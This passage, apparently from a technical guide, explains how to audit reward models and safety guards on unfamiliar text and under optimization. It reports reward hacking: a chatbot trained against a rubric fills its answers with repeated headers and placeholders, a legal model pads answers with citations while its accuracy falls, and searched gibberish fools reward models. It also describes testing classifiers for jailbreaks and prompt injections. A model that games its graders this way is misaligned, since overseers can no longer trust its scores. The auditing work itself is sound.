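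The language offset is an example of the constant that preference training leaves undefined. Zhou and colleagues found that the offsets partly agree between reward models. The same languages were usually at the extremes, but the correlation between two models' average scores by language was at most 0.59 within a model family and close to zero for some pairs from different families. If the offsets were arbitrary, they would differ at random between models, so something other than the preference labels, perhaps the earlier training on web text, seems to push the offsets in a common direction.

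Zhou and colleagues suspected that reward models inflate scores when they are uncertain. To test this, they measured how improbable each response was under the language model the reward model was built from, summing the surprisal of its tokens. Languages whose responses had higher total surprisal also had higher average rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The result depends on using the total, because the average per token was almost the same in every language. They defend this choice by pointing out that a language model splits text in an unfamiliar language into more tokens, so averaging hides the difficulty. Two uncertainty estimates built into one of the reward models also rose with the reward, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.43.

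Within a single language, the pattern often reversed. On chat prompts, more surprising responses mostly got lower rewards. So uncertainty can't be the whole explanation. A developer also can't correct the offset by subtracting a fixed penalty for surprising text, because in chat this would further lower scores that are already too low or are low for good reason.

An auditor can repeat the test by scoring human-checked translations of the same pairs, setting one cutoff on held-out data, and comparing the share of responses above it in each language. If the shares differ, one fix is to set a separate cutoff for each language, which Zhou and colleagues found closed 61% of the gap on average. However, this requires software to identify the language, and a common tool labeled 44% of prompts with Hindi content in an English frame as English. The reward model then accepted 75% of that text instead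 of the intended 50%.

### New subjects and longer answers

A reward model's accuracy can fall to about chance on a new subject. Reward models that Razin and colleagues trained on mathematics were right on 97.1% of held-out problems and 98.8% of problems from another mathematics dataset, but only 50.5% of the time on general chat and code. Reward models trained on chat transferred better, with 62.1% accuracy on mathematics and code, perhaps because chat data cover a wider range of subjects.

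For the mathematics-trained models, the normalized gap between scores fell from 1.60 to 0.76 when the subject changed. A reward model that can only guess should have no gap, so the drop was in the right direction but probably too small. Normalization again prevents a firm conclusion, because a gap of 0.76 standard deviations could correspond to a confidence of 0.51 or 0.99, depending on the spread of the raw rewards.

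A high benchmark score is little assurance that a reward model will handle unfamiliar text. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compares several reward models on RewardBench, a widely used test, and on RM-Bench, which has three levels of difficulty. A Skywork reward model with 27 billion parameters scored 94.3% on RewardBench. On RM-Bench it scored 88.9% at the easy level, 71.9% at the normal level and 42.1% at the hard level, below the 50% expected from guessing. The hard level tests whether a reward model can pick the factual response despite irrelevant differences in style and length. The topics and writing styles were probably familiar, but good style and good content usually go together in preference data, and these pairs separate them. An auditor can build such a test by writing a plain correct answer and a polished wrong one to the same prompt.

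Long factual answers gave similar results. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, tested an earlier version of the same Skywork model on answers of about 600 tokens, compared with an average of 93 in RewardBench. The model was right on 45.2% of pairs based on Wikipedia, 55.4% of scientific pairs and 47.7% of medical pairs. To make each pair automatically, Hu and colleagues had a language model write a question about a document, then answer it once with the document and once without. They labeled the answer written with the document as better, which won't be true for every pair.

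Unfamiliarity is only one possible reason for these results. Claude Opus 4.1, a general-purpose model from 2025, averaged only 58.3% as a judge on the same pairs, which suggests that many of them depend on facts a model can't know without looking them up. Hu and colleagues also trained another judge model, which had scored 54.2%, on 27,000 more pairs of this kind, and its accuracy rose to 68.0% without search tools. Unfamiliarity with the task therefore accounts for some of the difficulty, unless the model just learned to recognize the style of answers written from a document. A judge trained on such pairs that could also search for evidence reached 91.3%.

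Peng and colleagues tested whether confidence is informative on an ordinary benchmark. They used half of the normal-level pairs from RM-Bench to fit a formula that converts score gaps into probabilities, and measured calibration on the other half. Their reward model, WildReward, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.8%, against 8.8% for a conventional one. Discarding the half of the pairs with the smallest gaps raised WildReward's accuracy from under 80% to 87%. Score gaps can therefore carry useful information, but the pairs used for fitting and testing came from the same benchmark, so the ECE figures only measure calibration on familiar data. To test calibration on unfamiliar text, an auditor should fit the formula on one kind of text and measure the ECE on another.

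Their test of score levels is easier to reuse. They collected 948 responses from real conversations and labeled each as good or bad according to how the user reacted. They then computed the chance that a random good response scored above a random bad one, usually to a different prompt. This directly tests whether a single cutoff makes sense. WildReward, trained on graded single responses instead of pairs, did clearly better than the conventional reward models, but it had an advantage because its training data came from the same collection of conversations and labeling process.

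Reward models also have to score transcripts of AI agents, which may contain dozens of tool calls, error messages and changes of plan. *ToolRM* (2025) describes a test of single tool calls with 2,983 pairs, in which the rejected calls come from seven models and cover 20 types of error. The evaluators show the reward model each pair in both orders, so that a bias toward the first response can't raise its score. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) extends testing to whole transcripts, with pairs that differ in how consistently the agent plans, how it recovers from errors and how well it refuses. It also cites Long-RewardBench, a benchmark on which many reward models became substantially worse as the inputs grew longer. For agent transcripts, an auditor would also want to know whether a reward model's confidence falls when its performance does.

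### Randomly changed words and the energy score

Translation gives only one degree of unfamiliarity, so LeVine and colleagues also made random changes to the English summaries to get a range. They altered each word with a set probability, by deleting it, inserting another or replacing it with a random one. At a probability of 50%, one sentence begins "am forward to divi-divi murem your thoughts about cochin this relationship". They repeated the experiment with ten sets of random changes and measured accuracy, confidence and ECE at each probability.

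Changing a few words in the responses lowered the reward model's accuracy faster than its confidence, making it overconfident. As more words were changed, confidence dropped quickly and caught up with the fall in accuracy. Calibration error was lower on heavily corrupted responses than on clean English. Translating the responses had roughly the same effect as changing 15% of the words in the English ones, so the model was overconfident on translations too. Changing the prompts had little effect on calibration, regardless of the amount of change.

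The good calibration on heavily corrupted text doesn't show that a reward model can judge unfamiliar text. LeVine and colleagues point out that the original preference label may no longer apply to such text. If both summaries have become lists of random words, neither is better, and the expected accuracy against the old labels is about 50%. Any reward model that gives both lists roughly the same score will then have a confidence near 50% and an ECE near zero. Scoring them equally is the right behavior, and it fits the drift toward a constant that Kang and colleagues found in other networks.

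The experiment also compares corrupted text only with other corrupted text. Two strange responses can have similar scores that are both higher than any ordinary response's score, which matters if a best-of-n sample contains one strange response and fifteen ordinary ones. An auditor should therefore also test pairs in which only one response is corrupted. If that response was originally the better one, people need to label the pair again.

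LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar text from the rewards alone. They adapted the energy score, a detector for image classifiers, by putting the two rewards in place of the classifier's logits:

$$S = -\log\left(e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}\right).$$

If both rewards are low, $S$ is high, and the detector classifies the pair as unfamiliar. For image classifiers, the reasoning is that each logit rises with an image's resemblance to one known class, so an image with only low logits resembles none of them. The detector is practical because it doesn't need access to the reward model's internal state or training data.

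The method detected translated text moderately well. The AUROC was 63% for translated prompts, 73% for translated responses and 77% when both were translated, and it rose as LeVine and colleagues changed more words. But the scores for familiar and translated text still overlapped considerably, with a false-positive rate between 60% and 72% at a true-positive rate of 95%.

The weakness is in the formula. Adding a constant $c$ to both rewards gives

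$$S' = -\log\left(e^{r_1+c} + e^{r_2+c}\right) = S - c,$$

so the energy score inherits the arbitrary level of the rewards. A constant shared by every prompt would do no harm, because the auditor could move the detector's threshold by the same amount. A constant that varies between prompts can't be handled in this way. Rewards of 2.0 and 0.5 give $S = -2.20$. If the constant for another prompt is lower by 3, an equally familiar pair gets rewards of −1.0 and −2.5, and $S = 0.80$. A threshold of zero would flag the second pair and pass the first, although the training loss treats them identically.

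Zhou and colleagues' reward models gave English the lowest average score of all 23 languages. The energy score would therefore tend to rate English as the least familiar language and Hindi as one of the most familiar, so its AUROC for detecting foreign languages would probably be below 50%, which is worse than chance. LeVine's detector may have worked on translated summaries only because the reward model in that study happened to score them lower.

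### Scoring every one-token answer

All these tests depend on the auditor's choice of text. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided choosing answers by having ten leading open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the response to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, in one word. A vocabulary contains about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, depending on the model, including ordinary words, fragments of code, emoji and white space. Some of these answers are familiar, and others are very unlike anything in a preference dataset.

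The reward models disagreed more than one would expect from their similar benchmark scores. A smaller model from one developer gave its highest scores mostly to answers about love and wonder, and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. Another model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of code. Both would do well on a test that only compared sensible answers with nonsense, but they scored everything else quite differently.

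Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' rankings with human rankings of about 7,500 people, things and concepts, which visitors to a website had produced by choosing between pairs. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between two reward models was 0.55, which means that they put about 78% of pairs in the same order. Between reward models and people it was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. The visitors were not a representative sample and saw pictures as well as names, which accounts for some of the difference between their rankings and the reward models', but not for the differences among the reward models.

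Some of the errors look like associations learned in training and applied where they don't fit. The phrase "Black people" ranked around 200th among humans and, on average, around 6,600th among the models. Christian and colleagues suggest that names of minority groups appear too often in the rejected responses of preference data, where the surrounding text is hateful or unsafe. A reward model could then learn to penalize the name itself, and an answer containing only the name would get the full penalty.

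The reward models also tended to give common words higher scores. This association was statistically significant in eight of the ten models when the prompt asked for the greatest thing, and in all ten when it asked for the best thing. Part of the reason is that positive words are more common in English. After Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word is, the association remained in five models for "greatest" and only two for "best", but in eight for "worst". Word frequency shouldn't affect the quality of these answers, so the most likely source is the underlying language model, which learned from web text to give common words higher probability.

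This is compatible with the language results, in which less familiar languages got higher scores, because Zhou and colleagues also found that within one language, more surprising chat responses mostly got lower scores. A reward model can lower the score for a rare English word and raise it for a whole response in Hindi. Unfamiliar text therefore has no typical score level, and an auditor has to measure each kind separately.

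Many tokens scored badly on both the "best" and "worst" prompts, and a few, including evasive answers such as "depends", scored well on both, so changing the question did not simply reverse the ranking. For "best", nine of the ten reward models distinguished more sharply between mildly and very positive words than between mildly and very negative ones. For "worst", the pattern was the opposite on average, though only five of the ten models showed it. Christian and colleagues worry that asking annotators only which response is better may leave reward models poor at distinguishing bad responses from terrible ones, which matters if training is meant to avoid harm.

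This test is easy to repeat. The auditor writes a prompt that allows a one-word answer, scores the whole vocabulary, reads the highest- and lowest-scoring entries, and does the same with the question reversed. The test can uncover biases that nobody thought to look for. But it provides little direct evidence about long responses, which can't be searched completely, and it can't measure accuracy because the question has no correct answer.

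The level of a reward model's raw scores is also arbitrary. On the same prompt, the average score over the tokens that the models had in common was −30.4 for one reward model and +16.6 for another.

### Strings of random tokens

Random tokens are about as far as text can get from a training set. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used two recent Skywork reward models to score eight random strings for each of 100 prompts, along with GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. Each string was 2,048 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. On the reward model built from Llama, which had ranked first on RewardBench 2, the random strings averaged −3.4 and GPT-5's answers +17.5. None of the 800 strings scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. On the model built from Qwen, the averages were −7.9 and +8.1, and 1% of the strings scored higher than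 GPT-5's answer.

Each string shares a prompt with its reference answer, so their scores are comparable. A gap of 21 points means that the Llama-based model assigns a probability of almost 1 to the reference being better. The reference is better, so high confidence on this extremely unfamiliar text is not an error.

The test has a narrow scope. Even with no successes in 800 tries, the true share of random strings that beat the reference could be around 0.4%. Uniformly random tokens are also only one kind of nonsense. A chatbot is more likely to produce repeated phrases, pages of headings or half-finished code, and good results on random tokens don't carry over to these. Zhang and colleagues also found that gibberish discovered by deliberate search outscored nearly all the reference answers on both reward models.

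### Does unfamiliar text make reward models overconfident?

The measurements on reward models don't follow the rule that a network becomes more overconfident the further an input is from its training data. Hein and colleagues' theorem about image classifiers could suggest such a rule. In the table, a dash marks a missing measurement.

| Kind of shift | Accuracy | Confidence | Score level |
|---|---|---|---|
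| Responses paraphrased or translated, chat-trained models | From 75% to 67% | Normalized gap almost unchanged | – |
| Responses machine-translated, one small model | From 72% to 66% | Too high, with ECE up from 15% to 20% | Somewhat lower |
| Same pairs in 23 languages | Usually high | – | Higher for languages with less web text |
| Chat and code, mathematics-trained models | From 97% to 51% | Normalized gap halved | – |
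| Plain facts against misleading style, one large model | 42% | – | – |
| Long factual answers, one large model | 45% to 55% | – | – |
| Longer inputs | Substantially lower for many models | – | – |
| Many words changed at random, one small model | Falls, but labels lose meaning | Falls to match accuracy | Lower |
| Random tokens against good answers, two models | 99% to 100% | Very high and correct | Far below good answers |

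The rule holds best over short distances. In LeVine's experiments, the reward model became overconfident when responses had been translated or had a few words changed but were still readable. The small change in normalized gaps after paraphrasing also supports the rule, although it doesn't prove it. The rule fails at long distances. There, confidence in choosing between two corrupted responses dropped to match accuracy, and reward models confidently and correctly scored random tokens below real answers.

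The evidence on calibration far from the training data comes from one small reward model from 2023, so an auditor should repeat that experiment on the model being audited. If time is limited, the auditor should spend most of it on paraphrases, translations, new subjects and polished wrong answers, because these are more common in practice than random tokens and caused most of the measured errors.

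## Testing a reward model under optimization

A reward model can handle randomly chosen unfamiliar text well, as two recent Skywork models did with random tokens, and still fail in use. Random tests measure typical errors, but the results of best-of-n selection and RLHF depend on the model's largest overestimates, even if those are very rare.

### A rare pocket of overscored responses

Suppose a reward model scores 99.9% of a chatbot's responses exactly right, and the true quality of these responses is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 0.1% are of an unfamiliar kind, such as pages of headings. Their true quality is 0, but the reward model overscores them by 10 points. If a best-of-n sample contains any responses of this kind, one of them wins, and the chance of this is $1 - 0.999^n$.

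A second reward model has no pocket, only ordinary noise. It adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 to every score. Noise and quality then vary equally, so on average half of a winning response's score is true quality and half is luck. The averages can be calculated for both models:

| n | Chance of meeting the pocket | Winner's score, pocket model | Winner's true quality, pocket model | Winner's true quality, noisy model |
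|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 10.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 |

With ordinary noise, true quality keeps rising with n, though more slowly than the score. Adding the pocket makes true quality peak and then fall sharply, while the score climbs even faster.

A test on random pairs would favor the pocket model, which ranks about 99.9% of them correctly, over the noisy model, which ranks only 75% correctly. But the noisy model is a much better choice for best-of-1,000. An auditor who reads 800 random responses has a 45% chance of seeing none from the pocket. The pocket would also be hard to detect from the average score, which it raises by only 0.01 points.

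Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, simulated a similar contrast with n up to 65,536. In most simulations, the standard deviation of true quality was twice that of the error. When the error was normally distributed, true quality rose over the whole range of n. When the error came from distributions that produce occasional extreme values, true quality usually peaked at an n of around 100 or 1,000 and then declined.

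### The overoptimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements of this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs. They then optimized against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores.

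They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized chatbot $\pi$ and the one it started from, $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

This is zero if the chatbot hasn't changed, and it grows as the chatbot favors responses that used to be rare. For best-of-n it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 1.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at n = 10 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. Writing $d$ for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score followed

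$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with separate constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. The first term describes the early gains and the second the growing damage. Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-n peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and the reinforcement learning peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-n peaks at $d = 2.5$, or an n of about 1,400. Halving $\beta$ would double both the height of the peak and its distance from the start.

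The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and beyond that point more data helped. A larger chatbot gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to responses moving outside the proxy's training distribution, because simple independent noise would slow the gains without reversing them. They didn't measure how far the responses lay from the training data, so this is an interpretation. Their gold model is also only a stand-in for people, and any error it shares with the proxy won't show up in the curve.

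Later experiments found similar curves elsewhere. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) used mathematics and multiple-choice questions, whose answers could be checked without a gold model. Across three chatbots and four reward models, accuracy typically rose at first, then fell as n approached 1,024, while the proxy score kept rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

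The safe amount of optimization depends on how much preference data the reward model had. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and n up to 8,192. The peak gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, the gain in true quality can't exceed

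$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality, $K$ is the divergence allowed, and $p$ is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With $p = 1$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. Doubling the data justifies at most about 0.7 nats of extra divergence. The theory unrealistically assumes that comparisons reveal nothing about responses outside them, but the experimental fit was close. A developer therefore shouldn't reuse a divergence limit from one reward model for another trained on much less data.

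### A chatbot trained against a rubric

Overoptimization also affects newer systems in which a language model grades each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they tested the model on 1,000 questions from HealthBench-Hard, a benchmark that was not in the training data and whose rubrics were written by physicians. These answers were graded by GPT-4o mini and by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that comes from another developer and costs about 20 times as much.

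Both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. In a parallel run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. These declines did not show in the reward on the training questions, which averaged 98% in the medical run and 95% in the science run over the last 200 steps.

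When the two judges disagreed, the training judge was almost always the more lenient one. At step 600 of the medical run, it accepted 41.5% of the criteria while the stronger judge rejected them, and the reverse happened for only 2.5%. Late responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. In the science run, every late response reached the length limit.

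Yang and colleagues base their conclusion on the divergence between the curves, not the size of the gap. A judge that is always 10 points too strict lowers its whole curve by 10 points, but a constant error can't make that curve fall while the other rises. A judge whose errors vary with the responses could produce such a fall, for example if it penalizes headers more than people do. The templates and filler in the late responses make this explanation less likely. Most configurations had only one training run, so the exact location of the peak is uncertain.

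Their remedy is to randomly leave out some of the criteria at each training step. Dropping about half raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine. Peak scores changed much less, so comparing only the best checkpoints (saved versions of the chatbot) would have missed most of the benefit. Even with the remedy, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak.

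### When a penalty for drifting is enough

In RLHF, developers commonly subtract a penalty, $\lambda D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)$, from the average reward. They hope that a chatbot that stays close to its starting point will mostly produce responses that the reward model scores accurately. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

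Kwa and colleagues asked when such a penalty can guarantee good results. They write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V is true quality and $X$ is the error. The answer depends largely on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly the chance that the error exceeds $t$ falls as $t$ grows. The error is heavy-tailed if this chance eventually falls more slowly than every exponential function $e^{-at}$ with $a > 0$. Otherwise it is light-tailed, as the normal distribution is.

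Let $P(t)$ be the chance that the starting chatbot's response scores above $t$. Now make such responses more common, so that their total chance becomes $c/t$ for some constant $c$. Each scores more than $t$, so the average reward rises by roughly $c$ or more. When $c/t$ is small, the divergence is approximately

$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{P(t)}.$$

With $c = 10$ and a heavy tail, $P(t) = 1/t^3$, the new chatbot gives an extreme response 1% of the time at $t = 1{,}000$, and its KL divergence from the original chatbot is 0.16 nats. At $t = 100{,}000$, it gives an extreme response 0.01% of the time, and the divergence is 0.0025 nats. The average reward rises by about 15 points in both cases. With a light tail, $P(t) = e^{-t}$, a gain of 10 points requires a divergence of about 10 nats at either value of $t$.

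With a heavy-tailed reward, a chatbot can therefore have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small divergence. The proof carries over to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and a chatbot can produce any mix of finished texts if its token probabilities are adjusted. If true quality is light-tailed, a tiny divergence can change its average only slightly, so almost all the extra reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

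For light-tailed errors that are independent of true quality, the result is much better. The chatbot that maximizes the penalized reward multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{U/\lambda}$, up to a constant, and

$$e^{U/\lambda} = e^{V/\lambda}\, e^{X/\lambda}.$$

If $X$ is independent of $V$, the second factor doesn't affect how often each level of quality appears. The first factor favors better responses, so average quality rises as the developer lowers $\lambda$. Kwa and colleagues prove that it rises without limit if true quality has no upper bound. They prove a similar contrast, under slightly stronger conditions, for a rule that accepts any response scoring above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average quality of accepted responses returns to its starting level if the error is heavy-tailed, but keeps growing if the error is light-tailed.

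Assuming that error is independent of true quality is demanding. In one counterexample, true quality has a standard deviation of 1. Responses with quality between −1 and 1 have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, but the most extreme scores come almost entirely from responses with quality between −1 and 1. As selection gets stricter, the average quality of the selected responses therefore can't settle above 1.

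The pocket example breaks the same assumption because all the overscored responses have a quality of 0. If their quality varied as much as that of the other responses, the error would be independent and bounded. True quality would then dip to about 0.9 near n = 3,000 but recover to 3.2 by n = 1,000,000, where selection would pick the best of about 1,000 overscored responses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) includes steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement among the possible curves. An auditor who stops at the first dip or the first rise could therefore misjudge the trend.

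When error and true quality are linked, error with a lighter tail can be less safe. In one case worked out in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), true quality declines faster when the error has a lighter tail.

The theorem on heavy tails proves that bad chatbots with small divergence exist, but training may not produce them. Kwa and colleagues produced one artificially by adding a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to a reward model's score. The training software adjusted the penalty to keep the divergence near a target, but the chatbot still ended up repeating "the", and its reward passed one billion. Limiting each reward to a fixed range would have prevented this.

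In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave reward scores heavy tails without changing their order. They raised the absolute value of each score to a power and kept its sign. With a power of 8, scores of 1 and 2 become 1 and 256. Pairwise accuracy and every best-of-n choice stay the same. But under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the chatbot's score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the chatbot drifted. A ranking test can't detect this problem, so an auditor also needs to look at the distribution of the scores.

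### Looking for heavy tails in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia and the seven-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens and compared the scores with a normal distribution. The Pythia model's scores looked approximately normal. Starling's had a heavier tail than a normal distribution and one outlier, which left the result ambiguous. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 2, Starling's scores looked approximately normal. The Llama texts are arguably the more relevant test, since RLHF starts from a working chatbot rather than random tokens.

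The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they found added very little reward relative to how improbable it was. A chatbot that used it 1% of the time would gain about 0.026 points of reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model.

The evidence is mostly consistent with light tails, but it is limited. Both reward models are old, and a light-tailed reward makes a light-tailed error likely but not certain. Kwa and colleagues say the independence assumption also seems to fail in practice. They suggest this is why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization even though open reward models look light-tailed, but OpenAI's models might also have had heavier tails.

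Random sampling can't rule out rare errors either. If one response in 100,000 is badly overscored, a sample of 30,000 has a 74% chance of containing none, but a training run that generates a million responses will produce about ten. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and a later search found gibberish that the two Skywork models scored highly.

Tails can also differ widely between prompts, as Hsu and colleagues found when they estimated them separately for 500 prompts. Their results aren't directly comparable with Kwa's, because Hsu's team scales rewards to a maximum of 1 and calls a tail heavy when many responses score near that maximum. Still, pooling all prompts into one histogram could hide a few prompts with unusual tails.

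A language model's scores are bounded, so none of these tails is strictly heavy, but the bound still allows an overestimate of 10 points. Finding such overestimates is more useful to an auditor than determining which kind of tail a reward model has.

### Running the test

Before training starts, the auditor should set aside a reference judge that is not used to compute the reward. The judge should be stronger than the reward model and preferably come from a different developer, so that the two are less likely to make the same errors. If a program can check the answers, that is better still. People should also grade a few hundred of the responses the judge grades, including some from late in training, to check whether the judge's errors change as the chatbot changes.

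The auditor then plots the reward and the reference score together throughout training. The usual charts show only the reward and the KL divergence, and *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that neither shows the decline. Checking only the final version would also miss the peak, which Yang and colleagues caught by checking every 20 steps. Some test questions should come from outside the training data, and the full set must be large enough to distinguish a real fall from chance. With 84 yes-or-no results, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for 1,000.

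For best-of-n, no training is necessary. The auditor generates $N$ responses to a prompt, sorts them from the lowest reward to the highest, and gets a reference score $g_i$ for each. The expected reference score of the winner among n responses drawn from this pool is

$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, g_i,$$

because response $i$ wins exactly when the other $n-1$ come from the $i-1$ below it. One pool therefore gives the whole curve up to $N$, averaged over prompts. The test should go well beyond the n planned for use. A reward model intended for best-of-16 is safer if the curve is still rising at 1,000 than if it peaks at 20.

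If the curves diverge, the developer can go back to the checkpoint where the reference score peaked. Choosing the highest of many noisy measurements makes that checkpoint look slightly better than it is, so the developer should measure its final score on new questions.

A person should also read the highest-reward responses at several checkpoints, along with those on which the reward model and the reference judge disagree most. A random sample would contain few of either. Simple counts, such as words or citations per response, can help the reader decide what to look for. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal reasoning came to write responses that were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon, while its accuracy fell by 43 points.

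The auditor should record how far the highest-scoring responses lie from the reward model's training data. KL divergence doesn't measure this, because it compares the chatbot with its own starting point, which may already have been outside the data. In the legal case, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, while the logged divergence stayed below 0.01. Training software often reports divergence per token. If it did so here, the total divergence over a 500-token answer would have been up to 3.6 nats, which is not small.

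A more direct measure is the distance between each response and the most similar training responses in the reward model's internal representations. If the overscored responses are unusually far from the training data, more varied training pairs or a detector for unfamiliar text may help. If they are close to it, the preference labels may reward the wrong thing, such as length, and a detector would probably miss them.

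## Testing a guard on unfamiliar harms and sources

A guard is easier to test than a reward model in one respect, since every test message has a right label and an auditor can count misses and false alarms. Finding unfamiliar test messages is hard, because the usual way of splitting data makes the test messages resemble the training messages.

### Holding out whole datasets

Developers usually pool several public datasets, shuffle them and set aside a random fifth for testing. In cross-validation, they repeat this until every message has been in the test set once. Each test message then shares its authors, format and labeling rules with thousands of training messages.

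Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this flatters a classifier. The data were 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, 47% of them malicious. They include harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a chatbot's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email). The classifier was a linear probe, a simple formula that turns a language model's internal state at the end of the prompt into a probability that the prompt is malicious. A probe isn't a full guard, but it does the same job and takes only minutes to retrain. That matters for leave-one-dataset-out testing, which requires a new classifier for every dataset:

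1. Collect datasets from as many origins as possible, and merge any that share a template. Fomin merged two whose prompts had identical system instructions, which left 17.
2. Remove one dataset completely and train the guard on all the others.
3. Run the guard on the removed dataset, at the threshold planned for use, and record its miss rate and false-alarm rate.
4. Put the dataset back, remove the next one, and retrain from the same starting point.
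5. Report the result for each dataset, and only then a pooled figure.

Under ordinary cross-validation, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC (here, the chance that a random malicious prompt scores above a random benign one) of 0.996. When whole datasets were held out, the AUROC fell to 0.912, so the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Six of the datasets come with official test sets, but these didn't reveal the problem, because the probe's AUROC on them was 0.997. For probes on three other language models, holding out datasets lowered the AUROC by between 0.080 and 0.165.

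Some of this fall may be an artifact of pooling, which compares malicious prompts from one dataset with benign prompts from another. Different probes score the two sets, and their scales may not match. Results for single datasets avoid this problem, and some are worse. On one collection of prompt injections, accuracy was 94.5% on the official test set and 69.1% when the probe was trained without the collection. On another dataset, the difference was only 1.2 points.

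Even datasets of the same kind gave very different results. When each collection of harmful requests was held out, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench. Among harmless texts, it flagged 17.4% of business emails from the Enron archive and 0.4% of a set of general questions. The choice of language model mattered too. On one held-out set of prompt injections, the Llama probe caught 98.9%, while a probe on a small Qwen model caught none.

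Full guards also lose accuracy on new sources. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) retrained several guards on seven public sources and held out two others. They first relabeled all nine sources with one list of 15 harms, so differences in labeling rules should explain little of the result. Their main measure was F1, which combines recall (the share of harmful messages caught) with precision (the share of flagged messages that are harmful). F1 on the held-out sources fell from 91.3% to 36.9% for Qwen3Guard-8B and from 90.5% to 66.1% for Llama Guard 3 8B.

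F1 is hard to compare between datasets because it depends on how many messages are harmful. A guard with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate has an F1 of 90% if half the messages are harmful, but 64% if a tenth are. Accuracy helps to separate a change in the guard's performance from a change in the mix. If $A$ is accuracy and $F$ is F1, the harmful messages that the guard caught make up

$$\frac{F(1-A)}{2(1-F)}$$

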